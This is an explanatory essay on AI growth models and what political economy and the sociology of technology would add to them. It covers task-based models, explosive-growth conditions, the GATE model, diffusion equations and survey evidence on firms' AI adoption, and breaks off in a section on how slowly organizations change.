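# What political economy and the sociology of technology would add to AI growth models

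## How AI growth models work and what they leave out

An AI growth model is a mathematical model of how AI changes economic output over time by taking over tasks or research. Economists and AI researchers use these models to forecast output, wages and the pace of progress, and to judge whether AI could become transformative, with an economic effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Some of the models predict explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu define in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year, about ten times the modern rate. By contrast, US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

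AI growth models cover in some detail how machines replace labor. They cover far less about trade unions, dominant sellers of AI, politicians who protect a profession, agencies that take years to issue a permit, or offices that buy a new tool and carry on as before. Two fields study these things. Political economy is the study of how power, interests and institutions shape economic outcomes, and how those outcomes shape them in turn. A political economist looking at automation asks who gains, who loses, and whether the losers can stop it. The sociology of technology is the study of how groups, organizations and expectations shape which technologies people build and how they use them. A sociologist might ask why two hospitals with the same software end up working in different ways.

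### Tasks and weak links

Most current models divide production into tasks. In farming, one task is tilling the soil, which people once did by hand, later with an ox and a plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the version that Jones and Tonetti (2026) use in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, total output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ of every task i:

Y = Z × [ Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

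Here αᵢ is the weight of task i, and Z is everything else that makes the economy productive. Either machines or people can do each task: Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ, where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labor used on task i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are how much of the task one unit of each can do. Automation means moving a task from labor to capital.

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative, so a task that machines perform in unlimited quantity adds zero to the sum in the brackets, and output stays finite because it still depends on the other tasks. Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose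 failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose, for example, that AI made all software free and unlimited overnight. If software accounts for a share s of GDP, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so output would rise by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

The same formula gives larger gains when the automated tasks make up a larger share of GDP, and the gains depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, the kind a person could do remotely at a computer, at a third of GDP. Unlimited automation of all of it raises output by just under 20% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, output more than triples. These calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed, assuming that people who lose their cognitive work do not move into the remaining tasks and that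 nobody invests the extra output. For any given σ, the result is therefore closer to a lower bound than a forecast.

### Why the same models can explode

Weak links restrain growth only while some essential task still needs people. If people keep the last 5% of tasks and machines do the rest without limit, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at their remaining tasks.

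A country can double its factories in a decade but not its workers, so each new factory adds less output than the one before. If an AI system could do any job, investment could expand labor as it does trucks or buildings, and the added output could be invested in still more labor.

Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model assumes no new inventions. An economy saves a fraction of its output and spends it on machines and on digital workers, which are AI systems that each do the work of one person. Growth passes 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s here is the savings rate. They put the cost at around $15,000, based on the price of chips and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% is enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past. The $15,000 estimate is the weak spot because it assumes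 software that uses computation as efficiently as a brain does.

Automated research provides a second boost to growth, because every factory can use the same idea at once, while a machine serves only one factory at a time. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when the capital stock, including digital workers, grows by 1%, and let γ be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending grows by 1%. Growth speeds up without limit if β + γ is greater than 1. Using estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that β could be as low as 0.68 and still meet this condition, which implies a γ of about 0.32. With β at its conventional value of 1, an economy that doubles both its capital and its research ends up with about two and a half times the output, which is enough to more than double both again.

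Economists disagree about how much automating production and automating research would each raise growth on its own. Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give research a larger role in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors sends output toward infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads across tasks quickly enough.

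All of these results depend on AI replacing labor widely. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century, and they say regulation is one of the things that could prevent it.

### GATE

The research group Epoch AI combined these pieces into one simulation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). Anyone can adjust the simulation online. It has three modules, and the last feeds back into the first.

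The first module turns investment into effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Money can go into more chips, better chips or better algorithms. The second module turns effective compute into automation. Larger training runs widen the range of tasks that AI can do, and the remaining compute runs the trained systems. To find the number of digital workers on each of those tasks, the model divides the compute assigned to the task by the compute needed to match one human worker. The third module adds human and digital workers together within each task, combines the tasks with σ below 1, and includes capital and a fixed resource such as land. Part of the output goes back into chips and research.

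In GATE, a benevolent social planner decides how much to invest and who works where. The planner is an imaginary figure who controls the whole economy and seeks the greatest long-run consumption for a typical household. Epoch AI's modelers say they chose this approach "to avoid making potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". It is a standard shortcut in macroeconomics, and it keeps a complicated model solvable. It also removes most of what a political economist would study, because the planner has no competitors or shareholders, needs nobody's consent, and does not bargain over pay. The model does not produce prices, wages or interest rates, so it cannot show what workers earn during the transition.

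The GATE paper lists these gaps itself. It says the model misses "competitive investment dynamics, market power effects, and strategic timing of capability deployment". Users of the model can assume either that displaced workers move at once to tasks that AI cannot yet do, which is the default, or that they never move. Retraining, job search and relocation fall between these extremes, and the paper cites a large literature that finds such frictions substantial. The paper also lists rules that reserve work for licensed people, such as lawyers and judges, among the bottlenecks that later versions may include.

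Some of these omissions make GATE's projections too fast, while others may make them too slow. The model's planner counts all the benefits that research brings to others, which private firms ignore, so it invests more in research than a market would. The modelers warn that this creates a substantial upward bias and provide an optional correction. But Golub, whose review of the model Epoch AI published, points out that developers also ignore the harms they cause, including political instability, and that firms chasing a monopoly may overinvest in the short run. Real competition could therefore push AI development ahead of the planner's schedule. GATE also holds all technology outside AI constant, which its modelers think may make their estimates too low.

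### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, model an economy in which markets rather than a planner allocate work, and they start from history. They estimate that since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from automating more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the sector would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra capital and labor do not explain.

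They then run the model forward. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. One calibration (choice of parameters to fit data) treats AI as a continuation of past automation. The other is a scenario in which machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The figures changed slightly between the March 2026 draft and the slides for Jones's May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which has the same title as the essay.

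| | AI continues the past | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Sector that supplies the data | US private business | US computer industry |
| Yearly gain of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth, March draft | 2.0% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Growth, May slides | 2.0%, rising to 3.0% | 4.7%, then 7.3%, then 13.0% |
| Income, March draft | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

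Even in the fast case, growth is still well short of explosive in 2040, though it explodes later. In the slow case, growth eventually explodes if machines can ever do the last few percent of tasks. Otherwise it falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. These two paths look the same for the first 75 years, so growth statistics will be of little help in telling them apart.

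Most of the difference between the columns comes from the automation rate, the percentage by which the share of tasks still done by people shrinks each year. It starts at 1.7% in the slow case and 4% in the fast one. Jones and Tonetti combine it with σ into a measure of feedback, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ exceeds 1. By their approximate formula, Φ reaches 1 at an automation rate of about 1.75% a year. Private business is just below this threshold and the computer industry is far above it. Anything that speeds up or slows the handover of tasks directly changes the automation rate, and unions, regulators and cautious managers can all do that. Raising the rate just past the threshold would matter little for decades, because growth builds very slowly near it, but raising it from 1.7% to 4% would matter a great deal.

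The automation rate is also the least certain number in the paper. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each task was in various years, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' yearly gain over people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They instructed ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated a task, so the 1.7% reflects the use of automation rather than its invention. It therefore already includes the effects of past strikes, licensing laws and slow managers. Subtracting a further allowance for resistance from the slow calibration would count part of that resistance twice. The calibration cannot show whether resistance to AI will be stronger or weaker than resistance to tractors and typesetting machines was.

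Critics from the other side think the model predicts growth that is far too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that it contains nothing specific to AI. Investment in the model cannot multiply digital workers, and research improves all machines equally, even though firms would have every reason to focus it on the bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects robots to match typical human workers by about 2030 and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Weak links such as energy supply would remain, but σ would no longer tie growth to human labor. The objection has force because the model's calibration rests on decades of data from before modern AI. But it concerns what machines will be able to do, and leaves open how soon firms and governments will let them do it.

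### What is missing, and how much the modelers admit

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist commentary on Jones's essay, notes in passing that organizational and political change can also be a limiting link. Jones and Tonetti's task model has no obvious place for such a link, because its tasks are things a worker could do, such as fitting a windshield or managing a factory. A professional body's power to veto a machine is not a task, nor is a staff's willingness to use one. The model has a single representative firm, which takes prices as given and can automate without anyone's approval. Jones and Tonetti also assume that a task never returns from machines to people, which rules out a ban that forces firms to hire humans again.

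In his slides, Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 against training more radiologists, yet there are more of them today, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to weak links inside the job, since radiologists do more than read scans. A political economist would ask who may legally sign a diagnosis and who is liable if it is wrong. A sociologist would look at how the hospital department arranges its work around the scan. All three accounts fit the fact that radiologists are still employed, but they lead to different predictions. If Jones is right, AI will displace radiologists once it masters their remaining tasks, whereas if the law protects them, better AI will change little until the law changes.

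Many modelers know about these gaps. Trammell and Korinek's earlier guide, also titled *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, notes at the start that AI could transform market structure and the geopolitical balance of power, but covers only output growth, wages and labor's share of income. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek includes decision-making power and geopolitics among the open questions on his research agenda. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), begins to address one gap. It models the years to 2030 with displaced workers who must search for jobs in other occupations, so its results include unemployment. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

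There is little evidence for some people's suspicion that the imbalance starts with funding, and that philanthropists concerned with AI risk have favored growth modeling over political economy and sociology. Erdil and Besiroglu thank Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much work on AI risk, for supporting their review, but that is only one grant. Showing a preference would require comparing what such funders spent on growth modeling with what they spent on the other two fields.

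### The automation condition

Underneath Jones and Tonetti's model lies a simple rule about when a firm automates. Let p be the competitive price of having AI do a task, and w the cost of having people do the same amount of it. The firm uses AI when

p < w

If an AI system can process an invoice for $2 and a clerk costs $10, the firm switches to the AI system that day. Jones and Tonetti infer from this that if the AI system's cost falls smoothly, the switch itself saves nothing, because the firm switches at the moment the two costs are equal. The gain comes afterwards, as machines keep improving and people mostly do not.

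That conclusion holds only for firms that switch as soon as AI becomes cheaper than their workers. A firm that waits until AI costs a fifth as much as its clerks saves 80% when it switches. Such delays lower output in the meantime but make the later jump larger, so a late wave of automation could be more abrupt than an early one.

The rule leaves out factors that make firms adopt AI later or sooner. An AI seller with few rivals can charge more than p. Reorganizing work and getting permission both cost money. Workers with bargaining power can raise w, which makes AI more attractive, or win a say over whether the firm may use it. The following sections add these terms one at a time.

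## How long new technologies take to spread, and how far AI has spread

Not all firms adopt AI as soon as it becomes cheaper than people at some task. Some have not heard of the tool, some want to see a competitor try it first, and some have nobody who could set it up. Growth models can represent these delays with one extra equation. This equation has little effect on a model's results when technology improves slowly, but when technology improves as fast as AI might, the equation's form can determine whether explosive growth is delayed or never happens.

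### The adoption equation

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, introduced the equation to explain why education raises growth. They separated available technology, F, which is what the economy could do if everyone used the best known methods, from technology in use, D, which is what the economy has put to work. Each year D closes a share λ of the gap:

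dD/dt = λ × (F − D)

λ is the adoption rate. (Nelson and Phelps use different letters, and in their paper λ is the growth rate of available technology.) If F is 100, D is 60 and λ is 0.2, then D is rising by 8 a year. If F stopped improving, D would approach it in smaller and smaller steps.

Now suppose that F grows at a steady rate g. If D grows more slowly than F, the gap widens, and a wider gap makes D grow faster. If D grows faster than F, the gap narrows and D slows down. D therefore ends up growing at g as well, which means that it rises by g × D each year. Putting that into the equation gives

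g × D = λ × (F − D), so D/F = λ/(λ + g)

When λ is 0.2, D settles at 91% of F if F grows by 2% a year, and at 40% of F if F grows by 30% a year. Slow adoption therefore lowers the level of D, and by much more when F grows quickly, but in the long run D grows at the same rate as F whatever λ is.

The gap can also be measured in years, as the time since F was at today's level of D. This lag is ln(1 + g/λ)/g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Faster growth at the frontier shortens the lag, even as it widens the gap in levels.

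| Adoption rate λ | D/F when g is 2% | D/F when g is 30% | Lag when g is 2% | Lag when g is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 16.8 years | 6.5 years |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 4.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |

With λ at 0.2 and F growing by 30% a year, the economy wastes 60% of what AI makes possible, but it is only three years behind.

In this model, slow adoption spreads a sudden jump in growth over several years, but it doesn't prevent explosive growth if F keeps growing explosively. Suppose growth in F jumps overnight from 2% to 30%. If λ is 0.2, growth in D reaches 8% after one year, 14% after two and 25% after five. If λ is 0.05, it takes about nine years to reach 25%.

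Nelson and Phelps thought that λ depends on the education of the people who decide whether to adopt new methods. They pointed out that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier because they could tell promising ideas from poor ones, while the others sensibly waited until a neighbor had succeeded. They derived from the equation that the return to education is higher when technology advances faster. Anything else that raises or lowers λ, such as a cautious manager or a slow permit office, also matters more when technology advances faster. Doubling λ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises D by 5% in the long run if F grows by 2% a year, and by 43% if F grows by 30%. Obstacles that economists could safely ignore in the twentieth century might therefore matter a great deal in an AI boom.

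This result depends on adopters speeding up as the gap grows. Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler model, in which D equals what F was a fixed number of years earlier. With a lag of five years, D is 0.90 of F when F grows by 2% a year but only 0.22 of F when it grows by 30% a year. They found this model less realistic because firms should adopt faster when they are missing out on larger profits. That seems right for a firm choosing when to buy software, but less so where the delay comes from a five-year contract or a training course, which takes the same time however good the new technology is.

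To use the equation, a modeler has to know whether a forecast describes F or D. GATE's automation module forecasts F, so the equation could go between that module and the one that calculates output. Jones and Tonetti's automation rate already describes D because it measures use. The equation takes F as given, although adoption could in turn affect AI progress.

### The S-shaped curve

Researchers who study how a single technology spreads usually describe it with a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the share of American corn fields that farmers planted with hybrid seed. In the form given by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, the share of adopters at time t is

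M / (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

where M is the ceiling that the share eventually approaches, b is the speed of adoption, and a sets the date at which it takes off. Adoption is fastest when the share reaches half of M. One explanation for the shape is that people learn about a technology from its users, so it spreads like an infection, slowly while there are few users to learn from and slowly again when few people remain to convince. Another is that firms differ in size and skill, and a falling price reaches the bulk of them at around the same time.

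Fitting an S-curve to early data is a risky way to forecast how far AI will spread. In the first years, adoption that will level off at 30% of firms looks almost the same as adoption that will reach 100%, because both grow almost exponentially.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared the S-curve with Nelson and Phelps's equation when the frontier is moving. In their logistic version, leaving out anything the follower invents for itself, D grows at the rate

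λ × (1 − D/F)

The part in brackets cannot exceed 1, so D cannot grow faster than λ. If g is below λ, the ratio D/F settles at 1 − g/λ. With λ at 0.2 and g at 2%, that is 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 from the first equation. But with g at 30%, D grows by at most 20% a year and keeps falling further behind F.

The two equations therefore give nearly the same answer at past growth rates but opposite answers at the rates some AI growth models predict. Slow adoption delays explosive growth by a few years in one equation, and in the other prevents it for as long as λ stays below the explosive rate.

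Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, with the United States as the frontier, and their results favored the logistic one. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is evidence that a gap can become too wide to close. But most adults in those countries had hardly been to school, and the frontier was moving at an ordinary pace, so the finding may have little bearing on American or German firms facing AI.

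Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that catching up slows down because technology far ahead of current practice is hard to use. AI may be an exception. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, note that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training and on computers they already own. They also credit Anton Korinek with observing that AI could speed up its own spread by working out how it can be used in new settings, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies. In the equation, AI would then raise λ as well as F.

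Another limitation of the S-curve is that it counts adopters but ignores how much they use the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the measured spread of technologies no longer follows a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use. A farm with one tractor and a farm with ten both count as adopters, though the difference affects output.

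### Two centuries of adoption lags

The best-known estimates of how long technologies take to spread come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). It covers two centuries, 166 countries and 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Many national records begin long after a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. In their 2008 draft, they date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They left out almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology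 because the method placed adoption more than ten years before the invention.

A few very long lags pull up the average. In the draft, the mean lag was 47 years and the median was 35. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries did. Newer technologies also had shorter lags, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later they were invented. This trend was almost equally strong before and after 1950, so computers did not start it.

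Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, added a second measurement. They compared adoption curves for 25 technologies across 139 countries. A curve further to the right means that the technology arrived later, and one that ends up lower means that the country uses it less intensively, after allowing for income. The average lag was 42 years, and the average intensity was 47% of the level in Western countries.

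| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Over two centuries, poor countries caught up in how soon they got new technologies but fell behind in how much they used them. The internet, for example, reached the average country more than a century faster than spindles did, but the average country then used it at less than half the Western intensity. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. In the twentieth century, the difference in intensity caused most of the widening.

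Comin and Mestieri do not try to establish why intensity of use differs, but they mention possible reasons, including interest groups that use politics to limit a technology, lack of credit, and shortages of things the technology needs, such as roads for cars. Their model treats all of these like a tax on using the technology, which is one simple way for a growth model to include them.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, of the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies. They find an average lag of 41 years, but only seven years for 3G mobile networks and two for 4G. The 3G and 4G figures need some care because they are based on how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The lag also depends on the starting date. They find a lag of 37 years for electric cars because they count from a prototype that General Motors built in 1973, long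 before anyone could sell such a car at a competitive price. For AI, the count could start in the 1950s or with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

These lags give only a rough idea of λ, because a lag measures when one technology arrives, while λ covers all technology at once. If available technology grows by 2% a year, a lag of 42 years corresponds to a λ of about 0.015, and the internet's six years to a λ of about 0.16. Using the 42-year average for AI in rich countries would be a mistake, because it includes poor countries as well as rich ones, and railways as well as software. Lags have been much shorter in the countries that lead in AI, and for technologies of the same kind as AI.

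### How many firms use AI

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. By 2025, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, according to a Gallup poll cited by Appel and colleagues. They estimate that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Personal computers took 20 years to get from their first mass-market buyers to a majority of American homes.

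Countries differ in how intensively they use AI, as they did with earlier technologies. Per working-age person, Singapore uses Anthropic's AI system Claude about 4.6 times as much as the world average, while India uses it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. These figures cover only Claude, so they may miss people who use other AI systems.

Evidence about firms is harder to interpret. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, most often to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only an hour and a half. Over the previous three years, more than 90% reported no effect of AI on their firm's employment, and 89%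 reported none on its sales per employee.

The US Census Bureau found much less use over the same months. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey draws on about 1.2 million businesses of all sizes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a special supplement to the survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared this result with other surveys, and the US estimates for the end of 2025 range from 10% to 78%.

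| What the survey counts | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | Census Bureau, October 2025 | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for work | Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% |
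| Generative AI use by firms, weighted by employment | Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | 54% |
| Use of any AI by firms, weighted by employment | Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | 78% |

An imaginary town shows how such figures can all be true. It has nine shops with 5 employees each and a factory with 455, and only the factory uses AI. So 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 91% of its employees work for a firm that does. If 100 of the factory's workers use the tool themselves, 20% of the town's workers are users. If everyone in the town works 40 hours a week and each user spends one of those hours using AI, AI is involved in 0.5% of the town's working time.

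Measured adoption depends on a survey's definitions as much as on its weights. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and a firm that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. In November the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions". The reported rate went from 10% to about 18% within weeks. Most of that rise must come from the wording, because the rate under the old question had risen by only 4 percentage points in the preceding year. Joining the two series would therefore show a false surge in adoption.

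Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The Atlanta Fed's 78% is also weighted by employment, so something else must explain why it is more than twice as high. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the Federal Reserve's explanation is that the surveys phrase the question differently and differ in how much use they require to count a firm as using AI. They also ask different people, who know different things about their firm, and some may want to appear up to date. The Census question covers only the last two weeks, which would leave out a firm that tried AI earlier and stopped. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. Among the studies that Yotzov and colleagues reviewed, estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

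In a growth model, D depends on how much work AI does and how well, so a modeler would want the last figure from the imaginary town rather than any of these percentages. Counting the firms that use AI measures whether it has arrived, which the history of the internet suggests is easier than getting it to do a lot of work well.

### Wide but shallow

Studies of how extensively firms use AI have found limited use. Census respondents often use AI for three or fewer kinds of task, and Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms with AI use it to assist people with tasks, while only 2% have cut jobs because of it. At some firms, workers use AI even though the firm has not adopted it, and other firms have adopted AI that their workers do not use.

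Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure how deeply America's largest listed companies have adopted AI. They collected every paragraph about AI from the companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI is central to its strategy and operations). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5, and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results. In 2022, only 5% scored 4 or 5. Technology companies made up two thirds of the deep adopters.

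The law forbids false statements in these reports, which makes them more reliable than press releases. Companies still choose what to tell investors, and a retailer might use AI throughout its warehouses without mentioning it. The scores could therefore be too low outside the technology sector. But Yu and colleagues also found no link between a company's score and its revenue per employee, which fits what executives told Yotzov and colleagues.

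Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view for the whole country in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff. They did most of their analysis in June 2026 and conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They see small and mixed effects on employment, mainly among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

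Executives in the four-country survey expect larger effects over the next three years. They predict that AI will raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs. American executives predict a productivity gain of 2.25%. American employees, asked the same questions, expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Even if the executives are right, AI would add less than 0.3% a year to output, which is within the mildest of the three scenarios that Korinek, Jones and colleagues modeled. Executives can judge what their firms' current plans will bring, but they probably know little about what AI will be able to do in 2028, so their forecast may be most useful as a measure of how little reorganization firms have planned so far.

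### What the surveys imply for the adoption rate

The surveys allow a rough estimate of λ for first use, assuming every firm will eventually use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by the Danish central bank, reports that the share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The share without AI therefore fell from 85% to 57% in two years, which corresponds to a λ of 0.2.

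Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives the Census rate as 18% around the end of 2025 and 19.8% on 3 May 2026. At that pace, about 5% of the remaining firms start using AI each year, so λ is 0.05. Businesses had expected to adopt AI faster. Bonney and colleagues report that respondents' plans at the turn of the year implied a rate of 22% within six months.

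The difference between the two countries is probably due partly to the surveys, but it has a large effect on the results of the adoption equation. If F grew by 30% a year, D would settle at 40% of F with the Danish rate and 14% with the American rate.

Both estimates probably overstate λ for technology in use, because a firm counts as an adopter as soon as one department uses a chatbot. Deep use requires changing how people work, which took decades with electricity and can lower productivity before raising it. Nobody has directly estimated D/F for AI, because that would require knowing what the economy would produce if every firm used today's AI as well as possible. AI's capabilities are also changing so fast that firms may have already replaced the technology covered by a survey by the time the results appear.

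### Large firms, small firms and hiring

Large firms have taken up AI faster than small ones. In March 2026, 35.3% of American firms with at least 250 employees used it, the highest rate of any size class in the Census survey. Among firms with four or fewer employees, the rate was under 20%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) describes the same pattern. The Bureau now asks about AI use in 15 business functions, from finance to customer service. Adoption varies at least as much by industry as by size. In early May the rate was 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance, against about 14% in retail.

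The Danish study found larger effects on employment in smaller firms, although executives at large firms predict deeper job cuts than others do. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler linked an official survey of firms' technology to a register of every wage payment in Denmark, which let them follow employment month by month. For each firm that first reported using AI in 2023, they estimated a trend from its employment in 2021 and 2022. They then measured how far its employment departed from that trend, compared with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

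Before 2023 the two groups followed their trends almost identically. Afterwards the adopters fell behind, by 6% after two years and by 11% in late 2025. Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff account for the entire gap. Their employment was about 15% below trend, while large adopters stayed on trend.

The small firms hired fewer people rather than laying workers off, so their workforces became older. The shortfall was greatest among young graduates. In occupations where AI can do much of the work, employment at adopting firms was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Large firms also moved away from the exposed occupations, but they made up for it with jobs in other occupations. Wages did not change.

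Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. A firm that adopts AI early may be doing so as part of a wider plan to grow with fewer people. Two years is also a short time from which to estimate a trend, particularly during the recovery from the pandemic. If the adopters had been growing unusually fast in those years, some of them would have slowed down with or without AI. But the decline was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, as one would expect if AI was responsible, and a general slowdown would not obviously produce that pattern.

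Earlier research had found little effect in Denmark. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence up to September 2025 and reported effects there of less than 1%, although American companies that adopted AI had reduced their hiring of junior staff by 13%. Time may explain part of the difference, because the gap that the central bank found opened gradually. The data also matter. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis using the same firms' annual accounts, the result was consistent with anything from a fall of 8% to a rise of 5%. Most studies of adoption use data that could not have revealed an effect of the size they had first found.

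The Danish results are also compatible with the nine in ten executives who see no effect on employment. Managers may not count a job they never advertised as one that AI removed, and the small firms that adopted early are a minor part of the economy. Employment in Denmark's most AI-exposed industries has fallen, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the pattern across industries to firms that adopted AI. The rest arises because those industries contain more firms that were shrinking anyway, including firms that do not use AI.

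## Why organizations are slow to change around a new technology

A firm can subscribe to an AI tool in an afternoon. To get much work out of it, the firm may have to redraw jobs, retrain people and put its records in order, and it pays for all this before it sees any return. Some employees will lose by the changes, and a change in one department can upset the work of another. In the automation condition, these obstacles add a cost c to each unit of work that AI takes over. The firm uses AI when

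p + c < w

The invoices in the earlier example cost $2 each with AI and $10 with a clerk. If reorganizing the accounts office costs $1 million and the new arrangement lasts for 100,000 invoices, the reorganization cost per invoice, c, is $10. The firm keeps its clerks, and would keep them even if the AI were free. A larger firm that spreads the same $1 million over a million invoices has a c of $1, so it switches.

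### Electric motors in steam-age factories

American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace much of the delay to the factories themselves. In a steam-powered factory, belts ran from heavy rotating shafts overhead to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly used them to turn sections of the old shafting, each driving a group of machines.

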